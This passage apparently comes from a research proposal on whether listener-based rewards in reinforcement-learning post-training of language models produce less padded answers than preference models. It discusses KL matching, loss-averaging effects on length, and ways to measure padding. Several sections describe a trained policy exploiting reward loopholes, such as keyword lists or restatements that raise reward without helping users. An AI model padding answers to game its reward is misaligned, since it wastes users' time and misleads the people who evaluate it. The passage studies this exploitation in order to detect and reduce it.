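Wright and Suhr gave every run the same KL coefficient, β = 0.02. But equal coefficients don't produce equal changes in the policy. When rewards are small compared with β, the KL distance at the training optimum is roughly

Var(r) / (2β²)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward among the starting model's responses to a prompt. A reward with twice the spread therefore moves the policy about four times as far. If the preference reward had the larger spread, its answers might grow longer only because it had changed the model more.

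The remedy is to save each run at several fixed KL distances and compare runs at the same distance. Saving several checkpoints also shows how padding develops. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, length grew throughout training under plain GRPO, but rose and then fell with GR³. A single measurement halfway through could have made GR³ look ineffective.

KL distance adds up over tokens, which complicates the matching. A distance of 20 nats is 0.2 per token for a 100-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token one. The training objective uses the distance per response, so that should be the main basis for comparison, with the distance per token as a check.

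The experiment has to omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it enlarges small differences in reward and so hides the effect of a cap. Instead, the experimenter can divide each reward by one constant, measured on the starting model. The rewards then begin on a common scale but can still flatten as the answers improve.

### How averaging the loss can change length

The way the training code averages the loss can change how long answers become, even when the reward and the KL distance are fixed. Suppose a group contains two successes of 100 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and two failures of 400 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The code can average within each response and then across responses, or it can average over all 1,000 tokens. The table shows how strongly each method raises the probability of the successes and lowers that of the failures.

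| Averaging rule | Push on each token of a success | Push on each token of a failure | Total for successes | Total for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response first | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over all tokens at once | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first rule penalises long failures less per token than short ones, so it can teach the policy to write longer failed responses. Among successes, it favours short responses. If length is unrelated to success, these effects cancel on average because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Length drifts when either failures or successes have more influence.

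*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that this bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. It also found that several open-source versions of PPO divide by response length in the same way. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traced much of the effect to incorrect responses. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

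The choice of loss can affect response length about as much as a reward does. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with the same reward but two versions of the loss. One version, GSPO, averages within each response. The other multiplies each response's loss by the response's length, which cancels the averaging. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 2,611 tokens with GSPO and 3,940 with the other version. Qwen3-30B-A3B's averaged 6,757 and 11,014.

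Here the averaging made responses shorter. GSPO ignores updates that would change a response's probability too much, and in practice it discards more failures than successes. Successes then dominate the updates, and averaging favours the short ones. The longer responses were also more accurate, so the extra length was not all padding. Still, changing the loss can alter length by half or more while the reward stays the same.

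Advice conflicts on which rule to use. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends averaging within each response when length grows without a gain in accuracy, because long responses otherwise dominate the update. Averaging within each response gives every response equal weight, while the other rule gives every token equal weight. As the table shows, people can blame either rule because neither can do both when lengths differ.

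Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, tested the two rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, and found that the better rule varied. On one dataset, Qwen3-1.7B finished training with 44.8% accuracy with averaging within responses and 43.6% with averaging over all tokens. On the other, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with 31.7% under the first rule and 32.9% under the second. They propose averaging over tokens separately for successful and failed responses, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each group. This stops long failures from outweighing short successes without giving every response equal weight.

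The best main loss for comparing rewards is probably the sum of each response's token losses, divided by a fixed constant. This matches the objective, which is the average reward per response, with no division by length. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this choice makes the gradient noisier, which is another reason to use several seeds.

Using one averaging rule throughout may still not be enough, because the rule can affect the two rewards differently. A listener that usually succeeds gives most responses in a group nearly the same reward and the few failures a much lower one. With seven successes and one failure, the advantages are +0.125 and −0.875 before any scaling, so the length of the one failed response matters a lot. A preference model usually spreads its scores more evenly. The experimenter should repeat the capped preference run and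 the known-question run with averaging within responses. If the ranking of the two rewards changes, the result depends on the averaging rule as well as on the rewards.

### Measuring padding apart from length

The main measure would be the share of an answer's tokens that a reader can do without. A program would remove one sentence or clause, test held-out listeners on the relevant questions, and keep the deletion if their success doesn't drop. It would then repeat this on the shortened text until any further deletion would lower their success. Working from the shortened text matters when two sentences repeat each other, because either can be removed but not both.

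The program should remove only whole sentences and clauses. Listeners can often understand a text without words such as "the" and "of", so a program that deleted single words would count ordinary grammar as padding.

People then read either the full answer or the shortened one, and answer the same questions. If they do equally well with both, the deleted text was padding for them. The comparison should include reading time, because some repetition may help people understand faster. If about 90% of people answer correctly, detecting a five-point drop with 80% probability takes about 560 readings of each version, and detecting a two-point drop takes about 3,500.

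The choice of questions determines which reader's understanding is measured. One version would use only the user's question, and another would add the follow-ups. Reporting only one would favour one side of the argument in advance.

The second measure is length at equal usefulness. People use an answer to complete a task, such as deciding whether a tenant has to pay for a repair, and then rate the answer's usefulness. Ratings given before the task would be more likely to reflect the preference for length that the experiment is meant to detect. Plotting usefulness against length for each reward, across all length penalties and KL distances, shows how many tokens the answers trained with each reward need to be equally useful.

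The last measure is the gap in success between the training listener and held-out listeners. If the gap widens as the KL distance grows, the speaker is learning the training listener's quirks. A preference run needs the same check against people and a second preference model, so that both kinds of reward are tested for exploitation.

### A cheaper test without training

Most of the mechanisms make predictions about single texts, so an experimenter can test them before any training. The test starts with good short answers and adds one kind of text at a time:

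- a restatement of something the answer already says
- a list of keywords from the answer
- true facts that the user doesn't need
- a fact that the user does need, which the experimenter first removes from the answer

The last addition is a control. For each reward, the result is

(R(u′) − R(u)) / k

where u is the answer before the addition, u′ is the answer after it, and k is the number of added tokens. The utterance cost stays out of this calculation, because it would lower every result by the same amount.

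The rewards have different units, so they should be compared by the ratio of the reward added per token of padding to the reward added per token of needed facts. Suppose a preference model adds 0.004 per token for restatements and 0.04 per token for needed facts. A token of padding then adds 1/10 as much reward as a useful one. If a listener reward adds 0.0001 and 0.02, the ratio is 1/200, and an utterance cost can remove the padding with much less risk to useful text.

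The experiments should add each kind of padding in several amounts, such as 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. A reward that saturates will rise less with later tokens, while a length bias may keep raising the reward at the same rate. The short answers should also vary in how well the listener understands them before padding is added. Tests that use only answers that already give the listener 99% confidence can't show whether repetition helps a listener who missed something.

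Fein and colleagues' comparison of concise and verbose mathematics solutions is a partial model for this test, but their expansions mixed different kinds of added text, and they recorded only which solution scored higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to isolating one feature. It uses a language model to strengthen a feature of an answer, such as jargon, and collects human judgements on 100 pairs per feature. It then reports how often the preference model favours the altered answer and how often the model disagrees with the majority of people. The disagreement rate would be useful here, because some additions meant as padding may turn out to help.

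A low reward for padding in this test would not guarantee short answers after training. The policy may find kinds of padding that the experimenter didn't think of, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that results on fixed texts don't determine what training will do. It would be more informative if adding keywords substantially raised a listener reward, because training could then exploit an obvious loophole. Repeating the test on answers from partly trained models would also show whether new loopholes appear during training.

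### What each view predicts

In the table, the "resistance" view is that a listener reward stops rising with added text once the listener has understood. The "new padding" view is that added text keeps raising the reward because listeners are imperfect and the questions are hidden. "Padding" means the share of tokens that can be removed without loss to the user who asked the question, except where the table mentions follow-ups.

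| Run or probe | Resistance view | New-padding view | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Padding grows | Padding grows | No growth would refute the shared assumption for that preference model |
| Capped preference | More padding than with a known-question listener | No less padding with the listener | Equal padding would refute the claim that listeners add something beyond a cap |
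| Listener, known question | Padding stays near its starting level | Restatements and keywords increase | Growth as large as with the preference reward would refute resistance; no growth at any KL distance would refute new padding here |
| Listener, hidden questions | Growth stops once the answer covers common follow-ups | Growth continues into facts that few people want | Growth after held-out success has levelled off would refute resistance; an early stop would refute new padding |
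| All four with an utterance cost | Listener runs are shorter at equal usefulness | They are no shorter, or people understand them less well | Equal length at equal usefulness would refute a practical advantage for listeners |
| Added restatement | Almost no gain from a listener | A gain where the listener missed the fact | A gain after clear, complete answers would refute resistance; no gain even after answers the listener half understood would refute new padding |
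| Added keywords | Almost no gain | A gain with the training listener but not with held-out ones | A consistent gain would refute resistance; none with any listener would refute new padding |
| Added unneeded facts | No gain if the question is known | A gain if questions are hidden | A gain with a known question would refute resistance; none with hidden questions would refute new padding |

The experimenter has to define "almost no gain" and "growth" beforehand. "Almost no gain" might reasonably mean at most a hundredth of the per-token gain from a needed fact, and "growth" a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of padding. Without such limits, either side could claim that a small increase confirms its view.

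The rows can also give different results. A listener that is given the question might not reward restatements, while a listener with hidden questions might reward long lists of facts. Each view would then be right about one use of the reward, and a developer would need to know which use a task resembles.

The capped preference run could do the most to weaken the case for listener rewards. If it does as well as the known-question listener, developers could keep their preference models and add a cap and an utterance cost, instead of specifying the content of every answer.

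### Requests with no given content

The experiment uses documents because they supply the content that the listener has to recover, which many requests to an assistant don't. Someone who asks how to make a new colleague feel welcome, for example, has no particular set of facts in mind, so there is no m to put in the formula. A developer can substitute something else for m, but each substitute creates its own incentive to pad.

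One substitute is a reference answer, with the reward being the probability that the listener gives to it after reading the speaker's text. This reward favours answers that resemble the reference, although many different answers could be equally good. It also encourages the speaker to include the reference's padding. If the reference ends with three sentences of general encouragement, the speaker has to convey that encouragement to earn the full reward. Short references by careful writers would reduce this problem.

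The listener could also read the answer and try to pick out the user's question from several similar ones. This works for almost any request and needs no reference answer, but the speaker can succeed by repeating the question in its first sentence. A wrong answer may identify the question just as well as a right one. For a factual question, the listener could instead try to answer it, but then someone has to supply the correct answer.

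The third option is a set of facts or points that a good answer should convey. This permits different wordings and lets the listener test each point separately, but it brings back the incentive to cover everything on a hidden list. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, outputs grew longer under a rubric with no length penalty, without a matching gain in correctness.

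A developer could limit this by asking five people to write short answers independently and rewarding only the points that at least three of them include. This costs more than using a single reference answer, and it assumes that what most writers mention is what the user needs.

A second set of prompts should therefore be open-ended requests, used for both the preference runs and the listener runs. Separate listener runs would use the reference answer, the user's question and the shared points as substitutes for m. Only people can judge padding in these answers, because a held-out listener would need the same substitute for m and could make the same mistakes. One group could cross out whatever they would not miss, and another could compare the shortened answers with the originals. Even this may not work for poems, since a line can matter to a reader without conveying anything a listener could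 recover.
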